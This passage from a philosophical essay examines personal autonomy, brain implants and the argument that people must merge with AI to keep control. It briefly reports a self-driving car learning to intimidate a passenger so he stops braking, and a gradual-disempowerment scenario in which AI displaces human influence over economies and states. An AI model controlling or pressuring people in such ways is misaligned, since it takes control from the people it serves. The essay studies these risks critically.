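But the app may have taught him to be content. His second-order desires have causes too, and if we test them against third-order desires, we will have to test those, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later replied that a person need only be satisfied with their motives, by which he meant an absence of "restlessness or resistance". This stops the regress, but it offers little protection against AI systems, because a system that was very good at shaping its users would leave them with no restlessness.

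John Christman looks instead at how a desire arose. On his historical account, a desire is a person's own if they would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how they came to have it, as long as nothing had distorted that reflection. The philosopher Jon Elster's example of a distorted desire is the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides he never wanted them. Similarly, people who see only what a recommendation system selects may come to want only that, and they usually cannot see what it left out.

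Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) suggest in *Autonomy by Design* that a change in a person's values is authentic only if the person can become aware of it. Otherwise the person cannot judge whether the change fits with the other things they care about. The condition seems right, but it is not enough, since a person can know that a cult has changed their values, and be glad of it, without the change being authentic.

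Everyone's values come partly from influences they did not choose, such as their parents and their native language. A historical account therefore has to explain why some influences distort and others educate. Some philosophers answer that an influence undermines autonomy when it makes people less able to recognise and respond to reasons. By that standard, an AI tutor could greatly change a student's opinions and still leave her more autonomous, provided she also became better at spotting the tutor's mistakes.

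### Other people's part in it

Feminist philosophers have objected that accounts like Frankfurt's focus too much on what happens within a person's own mind. Relational accounts of autonomy emphasise that people depend on others for the self-trust and self-respect they need to make up their own minds. Some of these philosophers think good relationships help people become autonomous, and others think such relationships are part of what autonomy is. Runaway slaves are a difficulty for the second view, because they trusted their own judgement when nearly everyone around them denied that they had any.

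On a relational account, Harrell's need for helpers does not make him less autonomous. It matters more whether people treat his words as his own. If his listeners began to attribute his sentences to the language model, he would lose some autonomy even if every sentence were exactly what he meant.

Cavalli goes further and describes autonomy as a process that a person's brain, body and surroundings sustain together. He quotes the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who called being free from all outside influence "a philosophical fantasy". This is a fair warning against treating every influence from an AI system as a loss of autonomy. But he also places autonomy on a scale from complete determination to complete self-determination, and gives no rule for finding a person's position on it.

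In *Domination and Subordination*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) counts it as interference when someone removes one of a person's options, replaces it with a different one (by attaching a penalty, for example), misrepresents it, or credibly threatens to do any of these. On his account, a person is dominated when another agent could interfere more or less at will, even if that agent never does. His example is an employee whose boss could fire her for speaking about politics. Even if the boss lets her say whatever she likes, she can do so only with the boss's permission.

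Isaiah Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit argues in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* that open doors are not enough if a doorkeeper can shut them whenever he likes.

Non-domination is, strictly, an account of freedom rather than autonomy. The employee may have reflected carefully on her political values and hold them as entirely her own. Non-domination is still relevant to autonomy because someone who governs her life only while another agent allows it has fragile control over it. Pettit is mainly concerned with the choices that matter most in a society, such as where to live, whom to associate with and how to manage one's affairs. He thinks people have enough security in these choices when they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He does not require them to be self-sufficient, and he does not object to every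 power that one person has over another.

On Pettit's account, a dominator has to be an agent that is aware of its power. A company that can alter an implant's software easily meets this condition, but an AI system may not. In a thought experiment from AI safety research, two self-driving cars are on a narrow lane where neither can overtake. Adam, a nervous passenger in the front car, keeps applying the brakes. The car behind learns that it arrives sooner if it follows very closely, because Adam is then too frightened of a collision to brake. Adam has lost control of his journey, although nobody planned it. On Pettit's account, he is dominated only if the second car is an agent that knows what it can do to him, or if its maker knew and could have stopped it, so we need the other accounts as well.

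### Values, opportunities and skill

The philosopher Carina Prunkl distinguishes two dimensions of autonomy that AI can put at risk. The internal dimension is authenticity, or whether a person's beliefs, values and motives are their own. The external dimension is their effective ability to make choices and carry them out, which depends on their freedoms and opportunities. Harrell's implant greatly increased his external autonomy. The man with the videos has lost some of his internal autonomy, although nobody stops him from going to bed. Losses in the two dimensions also call for different remedies. A ban on manipulative design might help the man, but it would not help someone whose employer had left her no way to overrule a machine.

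Buijsman and colleagues define autonomy within a particular field, such as medicine or finance. It requires skilled competence, meaning the ability to make informed judgements in that field, and the authentic formation of values relevant to the work. A doctor could lose autonomy in diagnosis and keep it everywhere else.

Buijsman and colleagues count knowing when to trust one's tools as part of competence. A radiologist who sees a patient breathing during an MRI scan pauses it because she knows the image will be poor. An AI system becomes less reliable when a case differs from its training data, but it seldom gives the user such a sign. She may then feel sure of a decision that works against her own goals. Buijsman and colleagues suggest adding warnings, for instance when a case is an outlier.

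They do not regard every loss as a harm. A programmer who can no longer write code alone, but produces better code with an AI assistant, may have lost nothing that matters. They worry more about people losing control of their decisions and values. Losing a skill can also mean losing control of decisions, because a programmer who writes code decides some of what the software will do to the people who use it.

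### Richter's three levels

Richter asks what kinds of decision a person can safely hand to a device and, following the philosopher Christoph Hubig, distinguishes three levels of autonomy. At the operational level, a system chooses the means to a goal that someone has set, as driver-assistance systems do. At the strategic level, it selects or ranks goals within a broader aim, as a self-driving car does when it takes a detour to avoid traffic. The third level, moral autonomy, requires someone who recognises a principle as their own reason for acting and takes responsibility for it.

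Richter claims that a patient can delegate operational and strategic decisions to a device and keep her moral autonomy. A pacemaker, for example, works at the operational level, and nobody thinks its wearer governs less of her life because of it. People can leave operational decisions almost entirely to machines, within limits, and strategic ones partly, as long as they can still step in. They cannot hand over moral responsibility at all, because a machine only has dispositions to act differently under different conditions, whereas a person can make a commitment that others can hold her to.

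At the strategic level, Richter adds the condition that the patient can "comprehend, assess, challenge, or interrupt" what the device does. Richter describes a woman whose implant stimulates her brain to treat depression. The implant tracks her neural activity but not her location, so it might lift her mood at a funeral, where sadness is appropriate. In Richter's view, the implant is then making strategic decisions without the necessary context, which threatens the woman's moral autonomy because she cannot make sense of her own behaviour.

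The word "or" in Richter's condition matters a great deal. If any one of the four abilities is enough, the condition is very easy to meet, since a patient with an off switch can interrupt a device she doesn't understand at all. If she needs all four, hardly anyone with a closed-loop stimulator will qualify, because the pulses come too fast for anyone to assess them one by one.

Harrell's implant is also hard to classify. Richter classifies communication devices for people with ALS as operational because the patient chooses the letters and the system only assists. Harrell's language model does more than assist, since it chooses whole words, but it still works toward a goal he has set.

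A more general objection is that many small choices can settle a large one. A man might tell his AI assistant to protect his working hours. The assistant declines a dinner, moves a phone call and accepts a rush job, each time choosing the means to a goal he set. Three years later, he has lost touch with most of his friends and is known for taking rush jobs, though he decided on neither. Richter nearly concedes this point when discussing epilepsy implants, where apparently strategic issues "ultimately lead to ethical issues regarding moral responsibility".

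People have always drifted into careers and out of friendships because they make most of their small choices out of habit. But the man's habits would at least have been his own, while his assistant's settings come from a company and may push all its customers the same way. A better defence of Richter would strengthen the condition to require that users can assess the combined effect of a device's decisions, as well as each decision by itself. Even then, the claim that nobody can delegate moral autonomy is less reassuring than it sounds, because the man remains morally responsible for his life however little of it he has decided.

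### A hundred decisions

An invented example shows how much the accounts differ. Ruth runs a bakery. In one year she makes 100 decisions that matter to her, about prices, suppliers, loans and her own health, and 60 of them turn out as she hoped. The next year she uses an AI aid, which acts on its own recommendations unless she stops it. That year, 85 of 100 such decisions turn out as she hoped, but she reviews only 20. Of the 80 she doesn't review, 67 go well and 13 go badly.

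The philosopher David Enoch holds that the more control people have over their lives, the more autonomous those lives are. Ruth's control has risen from 60 to 85 if control means that her life goes as she wants, but it has fallen from 100 to 20 if control means making the decisions herself.

| Account | Ruth's year with the aid |
|---|---|
| Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin | No loss if, on reflection, she wants to be someone who delegates |
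| Christman | A loss if she would reject the way she came to delegate, or the way the aid changed her aims |
| Relational accounts | No loss from accepting help; a loss if she stops trusting her own judgement |
| Pettit | A loss of freedom if the supplier can alter the aid at will, even if all 100 decisions go well |
| Prunkl | An external gain if she can carry out more of her aims and still overrule the aid; an internal loss if it manipulates those aims |
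| Buijsman and colleagues | A loss of competence if she cannot tell which recommendations to check |
| Richter | No moral loss if the 80 concern means, or goals that she can still question or stop |

If the aid flags doubtful cases and she reviews those, 20 reviews might catch most of its mistakes, but if she picks the 20 at random, she will on average see only a fifth of the mistakes. The stakes of the other 80 cases also matter, because they might all be orders for flour or might include a loan secured on her house.

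The figure of 85 may be misleading. Suppose the aid gradually leads Ruth to care more about turnover and less about bread. More of her decisions will then succeed by her new standards, even if fewer would have satisfied her when she started. Pettit recounts a similar objection from Berlin, that if freedom meant getting what one wants, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. To compare the two years fairly, we would have to judge both by aims that Ruth accepts as her own, and people who disagree about authenticity will disagree about which aims those are.

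### Losing ground without changing

In the bakery example, Ruth changed how she made decisions. Her relative autonomy, meaning her share of control compared with that of AI systems, could fall even if she never used the aid.

Suppose Ruth makes all 100 decisions herself, as well as she ever did. Other people decide another 100 matters that affect her year, such as the bank manager who considers her loan and the wholesaler who schedules her deliveries. Then the bank, the wholesaler and others turn 70 of these matters over to AI systems. Ruth has the same memory, judgement and values as before and still settles 100 of the 200 matters, but AI systems now settle 70, when they used to settle none.

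She may have no reason to mind, since the bank's decision was never hers and a fair model might treat her better than a prejudiced manager did. But she has lost something if she could argue with the manager and cannot argue with the model. She has lost more if AI systems take over decisions she used to make herself, for example if a delivery platform starts to set her prices. A fall in relative autonomy is therefore most worrying when it takes away decisions that a person used to make or could influence.

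### Four routes to a loss

Augmentation could reduce a person's autonomy in at least four ways:

- The device acts for the user. A stimulator adjusts her mood, or an AI system finishes her sentences. This becomes a loss of autonomy if the device starts to choose her goals, or if its small choices settle large matters that she never considers. Patients themselves differ in whether they feel less in control.
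- Judgement withers. Someone who leaves decisions to an AI adviser gets less practice at making them, and may lose the ability to tell when the advice is bad. Switching the adviser off would not bring her skill back at once.
- Refusal becomes costly. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, a system that predicts whether patients who ask for opioids might be addicted. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises may find themselves labelled overprescribers, and risk losing their licences or even facing prosecution. They are formally free to disagree with it, but the penalty gives them a strong reason not to.
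- A supplier holds the controls. A company that can alter, reprice or withdraw a device at will is in the position of Pettit's doorkeeper, even if it treats every customer well. People can stop using an app, but someone with electrodes in her brain may need another operation to be rid of them.

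## The argument that people must augment themselves to keep pace with AI

Augmentation could cost people autonomy, but some of its supporters think that refusing it would cost them more. They rarely set out their reasoning in full. It needs four premises:

1. AI systems outperform people who rely on their own faculties.
2. People whom AI systems outperform lose control over their lives.
3. Augmentation can close the gap.
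4. The augmented person, and not the machine, holds the control gained.

The argument concludes that people who want to keep control of their lives should augment themselves. Because it concerns relative autonomy, it can succeed even if an implant leaves its user less free than she was ten years ago. But it fails if any of its premises is false. If augmentation cannot close the gap with AI, a healthy user has brain surgery for nothing, and if the machine ends up in control, her surgery will have helped it gain that control.

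### Who makes the argument

Ray Kurzweil has predicted for decades that people will merge with their machines. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected the non-biological part of human thinking to grow until it far exceeded the biological part. Oreskovic reports that when Kurzweil joined Subsense, he described the aim as merging the smartphone with the brain so that people could "expand who we are". Kurzweil is mostly hopeful because he thinks of AI as something people will become, which gives him little reason to fear it as a rival.

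Elon Musk worries that people communicate far more slowly than computers. In a September interview reported by the Chinese news outlet 每经网 in *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), he put people's peak rate of communication at about 100 bits a second, against trillions for computers. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. He said an AI system talking to a person would be like a person talking to a tree. He also claimed that any technology that sped up human communication would improve alignment between people and machines, meaning how well AI systems do what people want.

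In his 2017 essay "The Merge", Sam Altman argued that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will fight, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) quotes the passage with approval. Altman also thought that the merge had already begun, on the grounds that "Our phones control us and tell us what to do when". This weakens his case for merging, because if phones are an early stage of the merge and already control their owners, the merge has so far reduced people's control.

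Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, raised $252 million in its first funding round, according to Chowdhry's *Merge Labs* (2026). On its hiring page, the company says its long-term mission is to "bridge biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability ...", using molecules instead of electrodes to connect with neurons. In its January 2026 announcement, OpenAI repeats that mission and adds that technology becomes more useful when people can express what they want more directly. Both companies promise to improve on what users can do now, and someone could want that without believing in a race against AI. Neither company claims that people who decline a BCI will lose control of their lives.

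Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* makes the race with AI explicit. Its author finds it hard to imagine how people will "maintain our collective grasp on the world" without new technologies, and expects one of them to be a faster fusion of people and machines. The word "collective" matters because an implant that helps one person keep her job may do nothing for humanity's grasp on the world.

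### Better reasoning as a separate reason

In *Autonomy and Enhancement* (2014), G. Owen Schaefer, Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu argue that some enhancements would increase autonomy, contrary to the common objection that enhancement threatens it. Their argument does not depend on AI. Many of the main accounts of autonomy require an ability to reason. Gerald Dworkin's account requires a person to reflect on her preferences, and Christman's requires her to examine how she came to have them. Someone who reasons better can do both better, so improving her reasoning should make her more autonomous on any such account. If autonomy is valuable, this gives us an additional reason to want cognitive enhancement.

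This seems right. A woman who can follow a loan agreement is harder to cheat, and one who notices that two of her aims conflict can choose between them before circumstances force the choice. But autonomy requires more than reasoning. A brilliant man can use his intelligence to make excuses for desires that an app gave him, and a supplier that can switch off an implant has power over clever and slow users alike. Someone might also doubt that extra reasoning adds much once a person is competent, since we do not usually think that a professor of logic governs her own life more than a sensible plumber governs his.

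Their claim also supports fewer devices than BCI companies would like. The healthy woman's implant only sends her instructions faster, and an AI system that reasons on her behalf leaves her own reasoning unchanged. Schaefer and his co-authors have most reason to favour devices that would improve the person's own thinking, such as a stimulator that sharpened her memory or concentration, if one worked.

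Their argument compares a person with her earlier self, so it would still hold if AI progress stopped, while the argument for keeping pace with AI would lose its urgency.

### How far ahead AI systems are

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can finish. A model's "time horizon" is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's original chart showed this time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues find that models are still improving fast at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure.

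Training has driven gains in coding and mathematics, but models are weaker where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can learn from whether a program passes its tests, but nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was well chosen.

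Ordinary work also seems harder for AI systems than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

AI systems already outperform unaided people at much mental work, but the exceptions matter for autonomy because running one's own life involves many decisions with no verifiable right answer, such as whether to move to another city or what to do about a difficult brother. A model could outperform a person at every task with a measurable result, and the person could still be the better judge of these decisions. It would be unwise to rely on this for long, because the models are improving quickly.

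The premise is also slightly odd because hardly anyone who works with AI has to compete against it unaided. The healthy woman and her colleagues already direct AI systems through keyboards. To show that she needs an implant, one would have to show that people who use AI systems on a screen are falling behind, and METR's comparison of models with people does not settle that.

### Whether slower people lose control

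Being outperformed does not always mean losing control. Ministers give orders to officials who know far more than they do. A factory owner can sack a manager who is quicker than she is at every part of the business. The owner keeps control because the law recognises her as the owner, other people enforce the law, and the manager has to accept the result.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that arrangements of this kind could fail even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. They observe that economies and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and both also need people to do the work, pay taxes and staff the police. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this need because we have never seen it disappear.

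One account describes how people could lose their influence through a series of individually sensible decisions. A firm that insists on close human oversight is slower than a competitor that lets AI systems decide, so it gives up the oversight or loses business. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, which leaves people with less power as customers. A government that taxes AI profits no longer depends on what its citizens earn, and may become less responsive to them, as some states that live on oil revenue have. If AI systems also do the work of the police and army, officers can no longer protect citizens by refusing an order.

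Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or state payments, but have less and less influence over the economy and the state. In absolute disempowerment, they may struggle to afford food or energy. Relative disempowerment would be easy to miss because growth figures would look excellent.

The obvious reply is that the law can keep people in charge even if AI systems think faster. Parliaments can require a human decision before a court jails someone or a bank repossesses a house. They can also tax AI profits and stop AI systems from owning property. Ownership and elections have long kept many people in control of cleverer subordinates, and a machine's speed does not take away anyone's vote.

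Kulveit and colleagues recommend several of these measures but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. Limits on AI sacrifice some of its benefits, and the greater the loss, the more reason companies have to get around them. A country that keeps strict limits may fall behind one that does not. Officials may be unable to review what AI systems do without using more AI. Legal ownership may not help much either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

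This is a serious worry but not yet a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. They also assume that governments will keep giving way to competition. But governments sometimes accept the cost of a rule for decades, as they have with limits on child labour, and rich countries with such limits have not lost out to countries without them.

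Even if the scenario is right, it is a weak basis for recommending brain implants. The danger it describes is that economies and states will stop needing people, and an implant would help only if augmented people could do something that AI systems could not do more cheaply alone. Kulveit and colleagues list several ways to strengthen human influence that do not require surgery, including faster and more representative democratic processes, AI outputs that people can understand, and AI delegates that represent a person's interests at machine speed.

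Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI, remarks in *Human Compatible* (2019) that if people need brain surgery just to survive a threat from their own technology, they may have made a mistake earlier. He would prefer to build machines that defer to people. Hyperdimensional doubts that society will choose restraint, since the necessary limits would involve government surveillance and coercion on an unprecedented scale. That may be true of a complete halt, but it is less obviously true of Russell's proposal, which concerns how companies design AI systems and would leave people free to use them.

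### The bandwidth argument

Musk's case for closing the gap is based on bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between a person and a machine. He believes people think much faster than they can type or speak. "You just can't communicate through your fingers", he said in 2018. A direct link to the brain was meant to remove this limit.

Nick Bostrom was already sceptical of brain implants in *Superintelligence* (2014), although he takes the dangers of AI seriously and supports enhancement in general. He pointed out that implants can cause infection and bleeding, and that a healthy person can get most of their benefits from a device outside the body. People can also already take in information quickly. Bostrom put the retina's output at nearly ten million bits a second, and a large area of the brain interprets it. He thought the slow step was working out what information means, so supplying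 more of it would not make anyone think much faster. He was also doubtful about sending thoughts directly from one brain to another or to a computer, because each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, with no standard format like those computers share.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) tries to measure the speed of human behavior in bits per second. It counts the actions a person could have taken in a given time and calculates how much information it takes to pick one. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five characters a word, that is ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

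One might blame the typist's fingers. Zheng and Meister therefore look at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. These competitors first study the cube, then cover their eyes and turn it from memory. A cube has about 2 to the power of 65 possible arrangements, so knowing which one is in front of you takes 65 bits. A record holder studied the cube for around 5.5 seconds, which gives just under 12 bits a second with hardly any movement involved. Their other estimates are of a similar size:

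| Activity | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a cube before a blindfolded solve | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |

Zheng and Meister estimate that the six million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, and that the brain discards all but about one part in a hundred million of what reaches it. They use the term "the Musk illusion" for the belief that people have a rich stream of thought they lack the means to express. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second however many electrodes it used, so a telephone would work as well.

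By the typing formula, Casey Harrell's 56 words a minute come to a little under 5 bits a second. That changed his life because he started from about half a bit. A healthy typist already manages 10, so some current devices would slow her down. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* records about 5 to 6 bits a second for an ordinary mouse and less than half a bit for the BCI, which needs no surgery. Musk concedes that present devices fall far short of what he has in mind, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026).

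Musk's own figures also suggest that an implant would not close the gap. If people communicate at 100 bits a second and computers at a trillion, computers are ten billion times faster. An implant that made people a thousand times faster would still leave computers ahead by ten million to one. Musk must either drop the goal of matching computers' speed or explain why a person who is still ten million times slower would be keeping pace.

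Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts the figure of 10 bits a second as a rough guide but notes that the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies and tools. A faster stream of plans or meanings might exist behind the behaviour, and only experiments can show how fast it runs. The method also needs tasks with a right answer, so Zheng and Meister leave out activities such as dancing and dreaming. For the same reason, it can't easily measure how many bits a second someone uses when deciding to end a marriage.

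In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, whose company Paradromics makes high-bandwidth implants, grants that decisions may be slow but denies that they are all that matter. He imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a cat appears on a screen and the right hoop for a dog. Each picture calls for one bit. A paralysed player could send that bit and let a robot throw the ball, but he would miss out on playing. Angle also explains that a slow message may need a fast sensor, just as a speed camera has to take a detailed photograph to capture the few characters on a number plate.

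These are good reasons to give paralysed people better implants, but they don't show that healthy people need implants to keep up with AI. Healthy people already have the abilities that these implants are meant to restore.

### The slow part of the hybrid

If the brain is slow, it limits the speed of any system that joins a person to a fast machine. Jiang's version of this objection distinguishes the signals a device can record, the brain states that software can identify from them, and what the person means to express. More electrodes let a device record more signals. But a brain-computer interface may detect a word that its user is only reading, or an action she is about to abandon, so she still has to select and confirm what it sends. As devices improve, Jiang expects the limit to shift to how quickly people form goals and confirm them.

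Suppose the healthy woman takes 40 seconds to decide what she wants from her AI system and 20 seconds to type it. A perfect implant would eliminate the typing time, letting her give 90 instructions an hour instead of 60. It could not get her past 90, because she would still need 40 seconds to decide on each instruction. If the AI system became a hundred times faster, she would be the bottleneck for even more of the day.

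Something similar has already happened in chess. For some years after computers overtook the best human players, a person working with a computer could beat a computer playing alone. Programs then became so strong that a human partner could add little.

Supporters of merging can answer that the person need not approve every step. A few bits of information can steer something very large, as when a captain turns a ship with a word. Jiang's account supports this, since he thinks that even within one body, slow, simple goals direct fast, complicated movements. The healthy woman could set the aims and leave the rest to the machine. This is probably the best picture of how a slow person might stay in charge of a fast AI system. But she could also set the aims by telephone, so this answer doesn't show that she needs a BCI.

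Another answer is to have the AI system work out what the user wants before she puts it into words. Bashkansky, who left OpenAI for a company that builds thought-to-text models, imagines a morning in 2027 when she looks at some plots while wearing a headband. The labels confuse her, and the AI-written prose in the first paragraph annoys her. Software turns these reactions into requests for new labels and a rewritten paragraph, and sends them without waiting for her approval. Later, while making coffee, she briefly thinks about a lunch the next day, and her AI system decides to update a chart she might want to show her guest.

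This might save a lot of time, because the user doesn't have to form and confirm an instruction. But forming and confirming an instruction is how she makes it her own. The updated chart, which nobody asked for, is harmless, and she may be glad of it, but a system that acts on half-formed wishes will sometimes act on ones she would have dropped after a moment's thought. Angle thinks that letting an AI copilot do most of the work sacrifices agency, the wish to be "the driver in your own actions rather than a passenger". He proposes an implant that captures more of what the user intends, so that the software has less to guess. This should help, but only with intentions she has already formed.

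The most ambitious answer is to speed up the brain. Bashkansky hopes that devices that write to the brain will one day make hers as adaptable as it was at 18, and that by 2035 they will make her think faster than ever, even with her AI system off. Kurzweil expects the non-biological part of the mind to take over most of the thinking. Jiang doubts that a device could install a skill such as playing the piano, because the skill depends on the pianist's hands and on feedback from the keys. He leaves open whether a device could write facts into the brain. Nobody has shown that a faster human mind is impossible, but it becomes harder to say that the person has kept up as the machine takes over more of the thinking.

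### Who holds the control afterwards

In *We're not in the merge*, a reply to Altman's essay, Hudson (2017) pointed out that Altman assumes the machines will want to bring people with them. Musk's answer is that a close enough merge would leave no separate machine to want anything. In a 2017 interview that Bashkansky quotes, he said the AI system "wouldn't be 'other'—it would be you". It would relate to the user's cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, a set of older brain structures involved in emotion and motivation.

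The comparison is less comforting than Musk seems to intend. People plan ways to satisfy their appetites, but also ways to frustrate them, for instance by keeping biscuits out of the house. An AI system that treated the healthy woman as she treats her appetite for biscuits would often serve her, but it would also overrule her when it judged that she was being foolish, and she might not be able to object.

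Two philosophers raise a more basic doubt, whether the person who augments herself would still exist to hold the control. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and a related article, Nicholas Agar argues against Kurzweil's suggestion that people should eventually replace their brains with machinery. He models his argument on Pascal's wager about belief in God. Philosophers disagree about whether a computer could be conscious. If it could, someone who replaced her brain might live on with much greater powers, but if not, she would die and a machine that behaved just like her would take her place. Keeping her brain avoids that risk, and Agar expects that by the time replacement is possible, medicine will also be able to give her a long and healthy life. Agar concludes that replacement would risk her life for a modest extra benefit, so she should refuse unless she is certain that the machine would be conscious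 and would be her.

Neil Levy objects that this rule would forbid far too much. For example, it would forbid crossing the road to get a sandwich, because doing so might kill us. Agar's wager works only if the chance of death is fairly high, and Levy thinks it is lower than Agar supposes.

The keep-pace argument suggests another weakness in Agar's wager, which assumes that people who keep their brains will have good lives. If they would instead lose control of their lives to AI systems, refusing is less safe, and the choice is between a chance of death and a chance of powerlessness. Most people would still choose powerlessness over death, but refusing would be a much less attractive bet than Agar describes.

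Susan Schneider asks in *Artificial You* (2019) whether someone who merged with AI would still be the same person. She imagines a shop that sells brain enhancements, including a package called "Merge" that gradually moves all the customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. Kurzweil and many other transhumanists would expect the customer to survive, because they think a person is a pattern of information, whatever material carries it. Schneider objects that enhancement changes the pattern, sometimes drastically, and nobody can say how much change a person survives. She adds that a computer could copy the pattern while the original customer was still in the shop. The copy and the original cannot both be the customer, so having the same pattern is not enough to be the same person.

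Transhumanists usually reply that people already survive enormous changes. A woman of 60 has a much larger vocabulary than she had at six and few of the same opinions, yet no one thinks the child died. If each step of a merge were as small as a week of growing up, it would be hard to name the step at which she ceased to exist. Schneider could answer that the same brain persisted and changed as the child grew up, whereas the "Merge" package ends with no brain. And a boat taken apart one plank at a time eventually stops being a boat, so small steps do not guarantee survival.

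Neither Agar nor Schneider gives us a reason to worry about Harrell's implant, or about the healthy woman's as long as it only passes on her instructions, because both implants leave the brain in place. Their arguments apply to the kind of merging needed to match the speed of AI systems, which is a problem for the argument that people must augment themselves to keep pace. A modest implant leaves the user the same person but nearly as slow as before, and although a radical merge might produce something fast enough, she could not be confident that she would survive it to exercise control.

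Some transhumanists would not mind very much, since they might regard the merged being as a descendant and be as pleased by its success as parents are by a child's. But the healthy woman was supposed to augment herself to keep control of her own life, and a descendant's success would not give her that control.

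## Who is in control when an AI runs part of a brain implant

Software already makes some of the choices in the implants people use, though nobody has merged with an AI system yet. We can see where a user might lose control by following one cycle of a read-out device and one cycle of a closed-loop stimulator.

### From an attempted word to a sentence

Suppose Casey Harrell tries to say "Tell Jem I'm late". He doesn't press anything to begin, because the speech decoder is already running in the background. Its first step is to detect whether he is trying to speak.

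Card and colleagues report that every 20 milliseconds, the system counts how often the voltage at each of his 256 electrodes crosses a threshold, a sign that a nearby neuron has fired, and measures the strength of the signal. The neural network uses these readings to estimate which sounds he is attempting, and the language models search for words that fit.

At this point the system can replace the word Harrell chose with one the language model rates as more likely. If, for example, his brain activity favours "Jem" over "them" by three to one, but the language model rates "tell them" a hundred times as likely as "tell Jem", the system roughly multiplies the two. "Them" then wins by about 33 to one, and the screen shows "Tell them I'm late". Only Harrell can spot the mistake. This method helps him far more often than it misleads him, since people mostly say likely things, but the risk of error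 is greatest for his least predictable sentences, such as those with a nickname, a private joke or a new idea.

When he stops speaking, the software goes through the whole sentence again. One language model assembles candidate sentences and a larger one scores them for plausibility, so the final sentence may differ from the words he watched appear. In the newer version of the system, this second pass typically takes 1.8 seconds, or about five seconds for a sentence of 20 words or more.

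When researchers asked Harrell to repeat sentences from a screen, the newest decoder got 99.2% of the words right. Accuracy was lower in his own conversations. His sentences averaged just under 11 words, and a little over half came out perfect the first time, which implies about 94% of words were right if errors were random. Some of the difference is because he used older decoders for most of the study. He also changed how he spoke. At first he made sounds as he tried to talk, but later he moved his face silently, which tired him less and raised his speed from about 30 words a minute to more than 50. In tests, accuracy was over 99% when he made sounds and 96.5% when he was silent. The researchers let him choose, and he preferred the less tiring method.

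Harrell's main protection is that he can correct the decoder's sentences. In the 23,566 sentences he corrected, he changed about one word in eight. He left roughly 48,000 others unchanged, although he rated them only mostly correct. He may have judged that his listener would understand, which is a sensible use of his control, or he may have been too tired to correct them, but the figures don't show which. Later versions of the decoder trained on sentences he had confirmed as correct, so his ratings also influenced its later guesses.

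He controls the cursor more directly. He switches it on by looking at a button, steers it by imagining that he is moving his hand, and brings it back if it drifts. When he selects buttons with his eyes, the software still helps a little by pulling the gaze pointer towards the centre of a nearby button.

### When a copilot finishes the movement

An AI copilot does for movements what the language model does for Harrell's sentences. Lee and colleagues (2025) tested one in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*. Four people, three without impairments and a man paralysed from the waist down, completed the experiments wearing caps of EEG electrodes. A neural network turned their brain activity into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm.

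In the main arm task, each person had to move four blocks to four crosses on a table. A camera located the blocks and crosses, and the person steered the arm. Whenever it came within 2.54 centimetres of a block, it picked the block up automatically, and it put the block down in the same way at a cross. The paralysed man finished in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not finish without it, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). In a simpler task with one block at a time, everyone succeeded more often with the copilot:

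| Participant | Successes without the copilot | Successes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| First unimpaired participant | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Second unimpaired participant | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Third unimpaired participant | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The person chose which block to approach, and the copilot chose when to grasp it. The copilot's decision is a small one when the blocks are at least 12 centimetres apart, but on a crowded kitchen table the arm might pass within 2.54 centimetres of several things on its way to the one the user wanted. An early version of the copilot, which also used the direction of movement, once picked up the wrong block and twice failed to put a block down at a target. A user could undo a mistake, but only after a five-second pause.

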